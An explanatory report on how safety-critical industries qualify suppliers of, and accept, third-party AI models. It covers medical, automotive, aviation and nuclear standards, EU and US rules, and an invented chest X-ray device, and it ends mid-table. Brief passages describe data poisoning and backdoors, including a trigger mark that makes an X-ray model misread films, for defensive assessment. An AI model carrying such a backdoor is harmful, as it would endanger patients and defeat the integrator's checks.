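# Supplier qualification and cybersecurity management for AI models in safety-critical software

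## How safety-critical industries control bought-in software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It runs in infusion pumps, car brakes, flight computers and the control systems of chemical and nuclear plants. The manufacturer of such a product rarely writes all of its software. It writes the functions specific to the product and buys or downloads the rest, including the operating system. For some years, the rest has also included artificial intelligence (AI) models trained by others. Engineers in these industries have established procedures for accepting outside code, but they designed most of them for ordinary programs, and only some of the steps apply to trained models.

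Sources differ on how dangerous a failure must be before strict rules apply. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) count as critical any application where a wrong decision can seriously damage public health, life or property, and their examples include law and insurance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a narrower test. Its non-binding guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), calls for the fuller of two levels of documentation if a software flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury to a patient, a user or anyone nearby. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should assess this risk before taking any safeguards into account.

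Engineers call a potential source of harm to people a hazard. Whether a software flaw creates one depends on the product that uses the software. A display library that sometimes drops a decimal point is a nuisance in a hotel booking system, but in an infusion pump it can make a dose of 1.5 millilitres appear as 15.

### Why the integrator answers for code it did not write

The integrator is the firm that builds the finished product and is responsible for its safety. According to FDA, a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software generally gives up control of that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. An infusion pump shows why the integrator has to keep this responsibility. The developer of the pump's display library has probably never heard of the pump and cannot judge what a missing decimal point would do there, while the integrator knows the doses and alarms and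 knows that nurses will read the screen.

Integrators often cannot see how a part was developed, because the vendor treats its development records as trade secrets. FDA partly addresses this by letting the vendor send the records directly to the agency in a "master file", without showing them to the device maker. If the vendor does not do this, FDA says the software may not be appropriate for the device if the maker can give no assurance about the developer's methods and the risk remaining after safeguards is also unacceptable. A part whose history is unclear can therefore still be used if the rest of the design contains its failures. This second route is important for AI models, whose history is often unclear.

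### Six controls

Industries differ in vocabulary more than in method, and the method comes down to about six controls.

Supplier qualification means using stated criteria and evidence to decide whether a supplier may provide a part, and checking again later. For higher-risk devices, FDA recommends a thorough review of the software developer's design and development methods. It also wants the device maker to show how the device will keep working if the developer changes the software or stops supporting it. A supplier willing to negotiate can sign an interface agreement, which divides safety or security tasks between the integrator and the supplier. If the software comes from a volunteer project that gives its code away, there is no such agreement and the integrator is responsible for all of the tasks.

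The next step is to record details of the component. FDA's list starts with title, manufacturer, version, release date and patch number, followed by harder questions, such as why the software suits the device and what its design limitations are. Provenance is the broader record of where a component came from, how it was made and who changed it. Medical engineers use the term software of unknown provenance, or SOUP, for existing software in a medical device that was not developed for that device, or whose development records are inadequate. The medical software standard IEC 62304 has clauses specifically for SOUP.

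The acceptance test is the integrator's own check that the part works in the product. The developer's tests count towards the evidence, but FDA also expects the device maker to test the exact version it will ship, built into the device. If the maker allows several versions, it should validate the device with each. A new version also calls for a full regression test, which reruns the tests on the whole system, because the integrator doesn't know what paths the new code contains.

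An inventory shows which products contain which parts. Sheh and Geappen compare it with food labelling. A food manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of every ingredient, so that if a batch is contaminated, the supplier can alert all the other manufacturers who bought from it. The software equivalent is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on each other. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, also lists models, datasets and their properties.

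Threat analysis covers deliberate attempts to make a product fail. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) point out in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* that every outside component gives attackers another target. Vehicle makers identify and rate attacks on a vehicle system using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a formal procedure in ISO/SAE 21434.

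After release, the integrator keeps tracking the component for as long as anyone uses the product. FDA recommends reading release bulletins, which list known errors, and searching for other users' experience with the component. It also warns that a component available today may not exist in two years, while hospitals often keep equipment far longer. When a flaw becomes public, the integrator has to work out whether it matters in its own product, since a faulty function that the product never calls may do no harm. The integrator can publish the answer as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects a given product.

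An integrator can apply all six controls to every part and still miss a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. For example, engineers often use two computers that check each other because they are safer than one, but the second computer adds little safety if both run the same faulty library.

### The main standards by sector

Each industry has written its version of these controls into standards. The table lists the standards an integrator is most likely to encounter.

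| Sector | Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | IEC 62304 | Development and maintenance of medical device software |
| Medical | ISO 14971 | Finding, rating and controlling the risks of a device |
| Road | ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles |
| Road | ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for vehicles |
| Aviation | DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) | Software in airborne systems |
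| Aviation | ARP4754B (ED-79B in Europe) | Development of aircraft systems as a whole |
| Industrial | IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general; the basic standard behind many others |
| Industrial | IEC 62443 | Security of industrial automation and control systems |
| Nuclear | IEC 60880 | Software for the plant functions most important to safety |

A manufacturer that follows IEC 62304 still has to show separately that its device does its job. According to its publisher, IEC (2006), the standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

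The standards are also slow to change. The medical software standard dates from 2006 and has been amended once, in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, reported in July 2026 that the committee revising it had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and that the second edition may not appear until 2029. The current ISO 26262 is from 2018, and a replacement for its software part is in draft. Road vehicles are also subject to United Nations regulations. Schoitsch (2022), in *Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, notes that two of them, R155 and R156, require a security management system that covers the whole supply chain, including software suppliers.

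### What a trained model is

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions, but they produce a model by training it on examples with the right answers attached, such as chest X-rays that a radiologist has already read. The model is a program with many adjustable numbers, and it produces an answer for each example. The training procedure compares that answer with the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the answers match well. Stirbu and colleagues describe the wider process, in which developers divide the data into separate sets for training and testing, choose a type of model and its settings, train it, and then validate it on different data.

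The numbers left at the end are the weights, the learned numbers in a model that determine its behaviour. A formula shows the division of labour:

output = f(x, w)

Here x is the X-ray, w is the full set of weights, and f is the program that combines them. Training means choosing w so that the average error over the examples is small. A competent engineer can read f, which can be quite short, but f is much the same for a model that finds collapsed lungs and one that finds cats. The two models differ mainly in w, which may contain millions of numbers.

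Training a model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so most firms start from a pre-trained model, which another party has already trained. They use it as it is or train it further for a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. To fine-tune a model, the integrator starts from the supplier's w and runs the same training loop on its own, usually much smaller, set of examples. The resulting model's behaviour comes partly from data the integrator chose and partly from data it may never have seen.

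Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an X-ray model with a backdoor might misread only films with a particular small mark in one corner. An integrator whose test set contained no such films would not detect the problem.

### Three ways into a product

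Stirbu and colleagues distinguish three ways of building a third party's model into a product. The integrator can include the model as a library dependency, which makes it part of the application like any other software package. The integrator can also call the model as a service, or have the product load it as data at run time, typically by reading a file of weights at startup.

They argue that the model technically counts as SOUP in all three cases. However, the integrator's control over it varies considerably. A model inside a package changes only when the integrator rebuilds the application with a new version of the package. A weights file is almost as stable, but someone can replace it without changing any code, so the integrator has to control the file as strictly as the program. FDA's advice for ordinary software fits well here: on startup, the device should ideally check that every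 component is the right version and, if one is not, warn the operator and shut down to a safe state.

A model supplied as a hosted service is harder to control because it runs on the supplier's computers and the product reaches it over a network. The integrator holds no copy, so it cannot check the model at startup or go back to the earlier version if the supplier changes it.

Models also get into systems without anyone deciding to use them. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet running medical recording software, where a routine update adds an AI-enhanced predictive keyboard. A clinician used to the old keyboard fills in patient records without realising at first that a model is now shaping the text. Supplier assessment will miss a model like this if nobody knows it has been added.

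### The assumption that a model does not meet

The standards in the table developed around a process in which engineers write down what the software must do, turn each requirement into design and then into code, and test the code against the requirements. An auditor can pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, state that the aviation standards assume engineers specify the behaviour explicitly, can trace it, and can verify it with deterministic tests.

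Requirements traceability fails at the first step for a trained model, because training examples take the place of a detailed written requirement. For instance, nobody writes a requirement that describes what a collapsed lung looks like in every patient. Nor can anyone trace a requirement to a single weight, because individual weights have no meaning that a person can interpret.

Structural coverage, one of the usual measures of testing, is also uninformative for neural networks, the type of model most in use. It is the share of the code that the tests have exercised, and in ordinary software a low figure shows that parts of the code are untested. In a neural network, every input exercises all of the units to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, so the figure doesn't show how thoroughly the network has been tested.

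The problem with AI models is that their logic comes from correlations in data, so nobody can read it and compare it with what was intended. People sometimes mistakenly attribute the problem to unpredictability. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs.

Integrators have never been able to inspect much of what they buy, including closed-source operating systems, and FDA's guidance exists for exactly that situation. But an operating system's vendor has the source code and design documents, and can put them in a master file for the regulator to read. Source code shows a reader how the software will behave. The supplier of an AI model could disclose everything it has, including the weights and training data, and still no reader could work out from them what the model will do with the next X-ray.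 More disclosure would nevertheless help a great deal, particularly about the data.

Approval is still possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, using existing processes plus new kinds of evidence about the data, the training and the results. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that the route works. However, Cofer works at Collins, and the case was deliberately easy. The function only gives advice, and the two sides chose it for its low criticality. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm, so the engineers presumably had exact answers to compare it with. Collins could also describe how it had collected its data and trained the network, which an integrator that downloads someone else's model often cannot do.

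Aviation authorities are more cautious about AI in more dangerous functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, and the first release of a joint standard for machine learning, which its committee had scheduled for mid-2026, covers only C and D. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that laid the groundwork for the standard, explains why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. A more recent US study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), lists AI-specific standards among the things still to be developed. Medical device makers have slightly more guidance. The Johner Institute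 lists a published guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying the ISO 14971 risk process to machine learning, and recommends it as a checklist but finds its concepts inconsistent.

### An invented example: the chest X-ray device

A hospital device that flags suspected collapsed lung on chest X-rays can serve as an example. Both the device and its manufacturer are invented. In a collapsed lung, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. If pressure builds up there, the patient can die quickly. The device examines each X-ray as it arrives, moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list and drafts a report for the radiologist to correct and sign.

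The device can miss a collapsed lung, leaving the film to wait its turn in a long queue. It can raise so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. The draft report can name the wrong side of the chest, and a tired doctor can sign it. Under FDA's test, the device would very probably need the fuller documentation. The integrator could not avoid this by citing the radiologist as a safeguard, because the test considers risk before safeguards are applied.

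Three of the device's components come from outside. The first is an image model, which the integrator downloaded pre-trained from a public website and fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The device loads the model's weights from a file at startup. The second is an open-source inference library, which performs the image model's calculations. It is ordinary software whose code anyone can read, so it is a useful comparison for the other two. The third is a hosted language model, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It receives the finding over the network and returns the draft report.

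There are more parties behind these components than there are components. Sheh and Geappen distinguish those who create a model from those who host it. The website that supplied the image model's weights file did not train the model and may know little about how it was trained. The image model therefore has a creator, a host and whoever collected the original training data. Volunteers maintain the inference library, and a commercial supplier provides the language model and can change it at any time. The integrator has a contract only with that supplier.

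## Assessing the supplier of a model

Only one of the three outside suppliers behind the X-ray device has a contract with the integrator. Supplier qualification developed around suppliers that want the order and will answer a questionnaire or let an auditor in to get it. Many of the difficulties in applying it to models arise because that incentive is missing, and have little to do with how models work.

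Most models come from one of three kinds of supplier. An AI laboratory sells access to a hosted model on standard terms. An open-weights publisher puts a model's weights online under a licence, and anyone can download them without signing anything. A specialist firm trains a model for one task, such as finding collapsed lungs, and sells it to device makers.

### Purchasing controls in ISO 13485

ISO 13485 is the quality management standard for medical device makers, and since February 2026 it has formed the core of FDA's quality rules. Its purchasing clause first requires the integrator to write down what a supplier has to show. These criteria must reflect the supplier's ability to meet the requirements, its past performance, the part's effect on the quality of the device, and the risk of the device. A firm that prints the cardboard box may only have to fill in a form, while a firm whose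 software analyzes X-rays can expect an audit.

The integrator then evaluates the supplier against the criteria and records the result. It states its requirements in the purchasing documents, including, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making a significant change. It checks what the supplier delivers, more closely if the evaluation results were weak or the risk is high. After that, it monitors the supplier's performance and uses the results to re-evaluate the supplier.

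This procedure applies almost unchanged to a specialist firm. The integrator can visit the firm and ask who labelled the training films and how it decides that a model is ready for release. If the answers are poor, the integrator can buy elsewhere.

An integrator can still write criteria for an AI laboratory, but usually has to evaluate it from published documents. The laboratory's past performance is mostly in general use, and often with an earlier model. The integrator can monitor the service by sending it the same set of test findings every week and comparing the reports it returns.

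Open weights come without purchasing documents because the integrator does not buy them. The publisher does not promise notice of changes, although this matters less than it would for a hosted model. ISO 13485 does not forbid such a supplier. When the supplier evaluation is weak, the integrator must verify the item itself more thoroughly, and for open weights the integrator must rely almost entirely on that verification.

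Purchasing controls also depend on someone noticing that the firm has acquired something. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, by St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, reports a short quiz of 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in Boston in October 2025. Thirty per cent said they used pre-trained models in developing devices, and 9% were not sure. When asked how to classify such a model, 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". The quiz was small, and the paper calls it only an early indicator. But IEC 62304 has no class called "AI component", and a developer who downloads a free file creates no purchase order, so purchasing controls can easily miss a model.

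### Interface agreements

Car makers divide safety work with their suppliers under ISO 26262. The car maker first judges whether the supplier can develop to the required level of rigour. The two then sign an interface agreement that names a safety manager on each side, assigns every activity and lists the documents they will exchange. ISO/SAE 21434 has the same arrangement for security, with an example matrix showing who is responsible for each activity, who approves it and who only needs to be informed. Suppliers can also expect audits. Schoitsch notes that an auditing guideline, ISO/PAS 5112, had to be developed in parallel with ISO/SAE 21434 because the United Nations regulations cover the whole supply chain.

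An ordinary agreement has rows for requirements, code and tests. An agreement on a model also needs rows for data, labels and retraining. For an image model from a specialist firm, part of it might look like this:

| Task | Specialist firm | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| State which patients and X-ray machines the model must handle | Advises | Decides |
| Record the origin and labelling of the training films | Does the work | Reviews |
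| Rate the harm from a missed collapsed lung | Advises | Decides |
| Test the model on films from the hospitals that will use it | Supports | Does the work |
| Retrain the model | Does the work | Approves first |
| Investigate a run of missed cases | Examines the model | Examines the device and leads |

A laboratory's standard terms are in effect an interface agreement written by one side, and they tend to make the customer responsible for a particular use of the model. With open weights, as with an open-source library, the integrator takes on every responsibility that such an agreement would otherwise divide. An integrator can use a library's source code to do most of the work its developers left undone, but nobody can determine from a file of weights where the training films came from. The integrator is therefore responsible for tracing their origin, although only the publisher has the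 information needed to do so.

### Secure development under IEC 62443-4-1

IEC 62443-4-1 covers how a supplier of industrial control products builds security into its development. Its eight practices include setting security requirements, secure design, testing, handling reported flaws, issuing updates and telling users how to configure the product safely. A buyer can ask the supplier for a certificate showing that it meets the standard.

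If a third party developed a component specifically for the product, and the component can affect security, the third party's development process must meet the standard. For all other outside components, the integrator must have a process to identify and manage the security risks. A model that a specialist firm builds to order would fall under the first, stricter rule. Hosted models and open weights would fall under the second, which an integrator can satisfy with a fairly limited risk assessment, even though the suppliers of these models are the least transparent.

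Most of the practices also apply to a model's developer, because the programs that collect data and run the training are ordinary software, whose flaws need handling like any others. The exception is the review of source code for security errors, which has no equivalent for weights.

### Commercial-grade dedication

Nuclear plants have long had to buy parts from firms that run no nuclear quality programme. Under US rules, they can use such a part for a safety function after a process called commercial-grade dedication. The buyer defines the part's safety function and identifies its critical characteristics, the properties it must verify to have reasonable assurance that the part will perform that function. The buyer then verifies each characteristic using one or more of four methods: its own tests, a survey of the supplier's controls, inspection during manufacture, and a review of the part's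 performance record.

This procedure suits models better than the others do because it does not require the supplier to have followed any standard. For the image model, the critical characteristics would include the share of collapsed lungs it finds on films from the hospitals' own machines, its false-alarm rate, the time it takes per film, and its behaviour on films it was never meant to read, such as those of a child's chest.

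The buyer can measure all of these with tests after delivery. The buyer doesn't have to sample copies of a weights file, as they would with valves that vary from batch to batch, because every intact copy is identical.

A survey works if the supplier cooperates. The surveyor checks the supplier's controls for a named characteristic rather than asking about quality in general. For example, the surveyor might check how two radiologists settled a disagreement over a label.

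Source inspection mostly doesn't work for a pre-trained model, because the model has already been trained before the integrator gets involved. A specialist firm could let the integrator watch the final training run and the test that follows, but if the firm started from an open model, the integrator could not watch that model's earlier training.

Relying on a performance record requires the most caution. In Generic Letter 89-02, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed a record to be the sole basis for accepting a product only under two conditions. The data had to come from across the industry and apply directly to the critical characteristics and the intended use, and the buyer had to have verified that the manufacturer controlled its design changes. A hosted language model used to draft radiology reports would probably meet neither condition, even with millions of satisfied users, because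 few of them use it for that purpose and the supplier can replace the model.

The weak point in dedicating a model is the list of critical characteristics. Engineers can write this list for a valve because they know from experience how valves fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a learned model. Acceptance tests also cannot verify some characteristics that clearly belong on the list, such as the absence of a backdoor. The integrator should record these as unverified and design the device to limit the possible harm.

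### What suppliers offer as evidence

AI laboratories publish a system card with most major models, reporting their own tests and the weaknesses they found. Some laboratories are also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. The auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks, but does not test its models. St John Lynch and colleagues think the standard provides some governance but note that it is not specific to pre-trained models or health care. The integrator should read the scope of the certificate, which may not include the product it is buying.

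Another European standard, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for makers of AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. The Johner Institute reports that the EU listed it in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026 as the first harmonised standard under the Act. A firm that follows the standard may therefore assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standard is most relevant to specialist firms that sell complete AI systems.

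Publishers of open weights usually supply a model card, which briefly describes the model and its training, and sometimes a research paper. They may also point to a leaderboard. St John Lynch and colleagues advise treating leaderboard scores as a rough guide at best, because accuracy depends on the settings and the test data, and repeated testing on the same data can inflate it.

Some publishers expressly disclaim clinical use. The same paper cites Microsoft's statement that its health care models are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is". The evaluation has to address such a disclaimer because it affects whether the supplier can meet the integrator's requirements. The words "as-is" don't rule out clinical use of a model that the integrator has fine-tuned and validated, but the integrator then has to supply all of the evidence itself.

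| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Results of the laboratory's own tests and known weaknesses | Performance on the integrator's task; whether the service still runs the tested version |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor has checked how the firm manages its AI work | The quality of any particular model |
| Security audit report, such as SOC 2 | Controls over access and data on the supplier's computers | How the model behaves |
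| Documentation under the EU AI Act | Intended tasks, input and output formats, type and origin of training data | Performance on the integrator's task; independent confirmation |
| Model card for open weights | The publisher's account of training and limits | Anything the publisher left out, with nobody obliged to answer questions |
| Specialist firm's technical file | Tests on the actual task with patient data | The history of any open model the firm started from |

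The last row matters because a specialist firm has the same reasons as everyone else to start from open weights. If it does, its own records, however good, may begin only on the day it downloaded the weights.

### Contract terms

If the supplier will negotiate, the contract can require some of the missing evidence. Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, gives the example of a factory inspection tool that starts missing defects after the supplier updates its model. Without records of the model, its data and its changes, the factory cannot tell whether the cause is a cyberattack, corrupted training data or an ordinary decline in performance.

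The firm recommends requiring a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI and a provenance package, which covers the model's origin, training and fine-tuning history, validation, security tests and known limitations. The vendor should keep both current, take responsibility for their accuracy, and give notice of material changes before they reach production. If inaccurate records contribute to a failure, the integrator should have the right to audit the vendor and require its cooperation. The vendor should also impose the same requirements on its subcontractors and model providers. If the vendor will not disclose something directly, the contract can provide for a third-party security review or for escrow, in which a neutral party holds the material.

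Foley & Lardner also caution that a vendor's declaration may not be enough for a regulatory examination or a forensic investigation. A contract determines who pays if the declaration is false, but it offers patients limited protection. A small integrator is unlikely to get such terms from a large AI laboratory and cannot expect them from a publisher it has never dealt with.

### Who owes information under EU law

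European law puts some of these duties on suppliers even if the integrator can't negotiate for them, mainly through the EU AI Act of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and rewriting parts of Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Open-source suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
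| Written agreement on information and technical access (AI Act, Article 25(4)) | Integrator and supplier | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | Exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model |
| Help for a firm that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one (Article 25(2)) | The system's original provider | Same dates | No separate rule in the article |
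| Documentation for integrators (Article 53) | Developer of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Due diligence on components (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13) | Integrator | 11 December 2027 | The integrator must cover their components too |

The Act places most duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system. For a medical device that contains AI and needs outside assessment, the provider is normally the device's manufacturer, which is also the integrator. Article 25(4) requires the manufacturer to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, capabilities and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added the words "AI model" to the list of things supplied, making clear that models are covered. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable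 by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Those fines apply to "operators", and the Act's definition of that term does not mention component suppliers, so it is not obvious that they apply to a specialist firm selling only a narrow model.

Article 25(2) applies instead when a firm changes an AI system already on the market, or its purpose, so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a laboratory can easily add that statement to its terms of use. Article 25(4) has no such exemption, but a laboratory can avoid its duties under that article by declining to sell for medical use.

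Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and it must include the type and origin of the training data. This duty does not apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, except for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of the training content.

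Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts most publishers of open general-purpose models from documenting them for integrators, but Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement between the publisher and the integrator. An integrator that downloaded the weights from a website may have no one to sign it with. For an open model that is not general-purpose, such as a simple image classifier, neither article requires the publisher to provide documentation or sign an agreement.

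How the Act applies also depends on the sector. It regulates cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own legislation, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. That legislation is to incorporate the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and data (Articles 8 to 15), but not Article 25. Car makers may therefore have to rely on their interface agreements. Medical devices stay directly under the Act for now. By August 2027, however, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it may limit Articles 17 to 25 in those cases.

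The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, requires manufacturers that integrate third-party components, including free software from volunteers, to exercise due diligence so that those components do not compromise the product's security. The Act's recitals suggest checking a component's history of security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running additional security tests. The Act exempts medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products, which already have their own rules, so among the industries discussed here it matters most for plant controls. It is uncertain how the Act applies to models, because it defines software as computer code and a file of weights is a set of numbers.

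### The dispute over duties on model developers

In the United States, the extent of a model developer's obligations to a device maker is unsettled. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA asked manufacturers to explain any pre-trained models they used, specify the pre-training dataset and say how they obtained the model. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body that represents several leading developers of general-purpose models, objected that the draft did not make clear whether these requests covered general-purpose models.

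In its letter, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked FDA to clarify the position of outside developers and emphasise that they should not be subject to the Quality System Regulation, as FDA's quality rules for device makers were then called. It argued that uses differ in risk and that the device maker should fit the safeguards to the use. It added that cloud providers may have no access to a model's training data, so FDA should look at performance results rather than data transparency.

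The association's request about the quality rules is more modest than it sounds, because FDA already exempts firms that make only components and merely encourages them to follow the relevant parts of the rules. The exemption works because device makers impose requirements on component makers through purchasing controls, and a valve maker, for example, suffers if it loses the order. A large AI laboratory would hardly notice losing one device maker as a customer, so it has less reason to accept such requirements. The association relies on the device maker to control the risk but does not explain how the device maker would obtain what it needs to do so.

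The argument about data is weaker. A company that only hosts a model may lack the training data, but the company that trained the model had it, and the letter's conclusion covers both. The integrator also needs to know what the training set contained to rule out overlap with its own test set, because the model will tend to score better on films it was trained on than on films from new patients. The association is right, though, that disclosure cannot replace testing.

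St John Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Dundalk Institute of Technology in Ireland, take the device maker's perspective in their response to the letter. They argue that if the manufacturer carries the responsibility, ISO 13485 is not sufficient without additional clarity and regulatory guidance on pre-trained models. When suppliers do not provide adequate information, they say, the onus is on the manufacturer, which should validate for the worst case. They offer a checklist for the model itself and suggest that IEC publish it as a technical report. They too have a stake in the outcome, as one of them works for the device maker Brainlab and two sit on standards committees.

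Their case against ISO 13485 is based mainly on the risks of pre-trained models, not on the standard's clauses, which are fairly sound. The standard allows an integrator to write a criterion about training data or to verify a poorly documented model more thoroughly. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device industry groups take a similar view of monitoring after release. However, the standard does not specify which criteria a model requires, and the answers to the Boston quiz suggest that many firms would need that guidance. Even the Consumer Technology Association accepts, in another letter to FDA, that existing device rules will probably need "meaningful adaptation" for generative AI.

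Guidance would therefore help, but it would not produce information that a supplier withholds. Many entries in the Dundalk checklist concern the level of documentation the supplier provides, and for open weights there may be none for any of them. Under YY/T 1833.5, the Chinese standard against which the researchers compared their checklist, the model's provider should declare its robustness and expected performance after fine-tuning, among other things. The standard is only recommended, so it also depends on the provider's willingness to disclose this information.

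Both sides make the integrator responsible, even though the developer has the information. Full quality-system rules for every model developer would be burdensome and unenforceable against an anonymous publisher. A narrower duty would meet most of the need. Developers would have to disclose known limitations and test conditions, answer questions about data in confidence, and give notice before a change. In Europe, Article 25(4) could come close to this, depending on what the agreements contain.

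FDA is considering a voluntary version. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to HLTH (2026), model developers could file confidential information with the agency on training methods, known limitations, safety measures and health care evaluations, and device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions. This would extend the master files that FDA already accepts for ordinary software to general-purpose models. On testing, the paper is close to the trade association's position. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the paper as proposing to evaluate the final device and not the underlying model alone, though the paper also lists limited visibility into outside models among the risks.

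FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open how work should be divided after release. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks how manufacturers and others should share the monitoring, and notes that a device may change because an outside developer updates its model. The FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it does not bind anyone yet. It had a comment deadline of 19 October 2026 and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. A voluntary file would suit laboratories that want medical customers, but it would not help with a publisher that does not respond to inquiries.

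### Qualifying the suppliers of the X-ray device

Under the current rules, the inference library is the easiest case for the integrator of the X-ray device. The volunteers who maintain it will not sign anything, but their work is public, so the integrator can see how many people maintain the code, how quickly they fixed past security flaws and whether they test each release. The checks in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act are a sensible list to use here, although the Act does not apply to medical devices. If the project looks well maintained, the integrator can approve the library and accept that it may have to repair the code itself one day.

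Suppose that the supplier of the hosted language model provides a system card, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a security audit report, but refuses a visit from the integrator. The integrator first checks whether the terms of use allow a medical purpose, because a prohibition ends the assessment. If the terms allow it, the documents support a finding that the supplier runs a secure and orderly service, but they contain no information on whether the model will change "left" to "right" in a radiology report.

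The integrator can reasonably approve this supplier for drafting only, on two conditions. The device must keep sorting films when the service is down, and ordinary software must compare the side named in each draft with the side in the original finding. The integrator should seek a clause requiring notice of changes, and re-evaluate the supplier at every new version. If the integrator sells the device in Europe, it will also need the written agreement under Article 25(4) from August 2028. A device already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

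The image model has no supplier that the integrator can qualify in the ordinary sense. The website that hosts the file is responsible only for delivering it intact. A university group might have created the model, described the training photographs in one paragraph of its model card, and not replied to questions. European law gives the integrator no right to an answer, because the model is open and does not count as general-purpose. If the integrator sells in the United States, the FDA may still ask which dataset the group used.

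The integrator could instead buy from a specialist firm. This would cost more, but the firm would provide an interface agreement, records of the labelling and someone to call when the model misses a case. The integrator should ask early which open model the firm started from, since it may be the same university file. If the integrator keeps the downloaded model, its records should state plainly that it could not qualify the creator. Approval will then depend on what the integrator can establish about the model itself.

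## Accepting a pre-trained model as software of unknown provenance

Under the SOUP clauses of IEC 62304, the integrator does all of the work, so the clauses suit the X-ray device's image model, whose creator does not answer questions.

### What the standard requires

The current version of IEC 62304 consolidates the standard and its amendment (IEC, 2015). According to the Johner Institute, the committee withdrew an earlier draft of the second edition around the start of 2022, and the next step in the new attempt is a second committee draft. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the revision will replace the three safety classes with two levels and extend the standard to health care software in general.

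Until then, the classes run from A, where a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, to C, where it can lead to death or serious injury. The integrator must choose the class on the assumption that the software will fail. A patient can die if the image model misses a collapsed lung, so the model belongs in class C, where every SOUP clause applies. Most of these clauses do not apply in class A.

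Stirbu and colleagues pick out the clauses that concern SOUP. The X-ray device's inference library shows how they work for ordinary software.

| Clause | What the integrator must do | For the inference library |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.5 | Plan how to integrate the item and test the result | Build it in and run calculations with known answers |
| 5.1.7 | Plan risk management, including the risks from SOUP | Add the library to the plan |
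| 5.3.3 | Specify the functions and performance the device needs from the item | Correct results, within a set time |
| 5.3.4 | Specify the hardware and software the item needs | Processor, memory, operating system |
| 7.1.3 | Evaluate the supplier's published list of anomalies for the version in use | Read the project's public bug list |
| 7.4.1 and 7.4.2 | Analyse changes for new dangers and for effects on existing safeguards | Read the change notes and compare the code |
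| 8.1.2 | Record the title, manufacturer and a unique designator | One line in a register |

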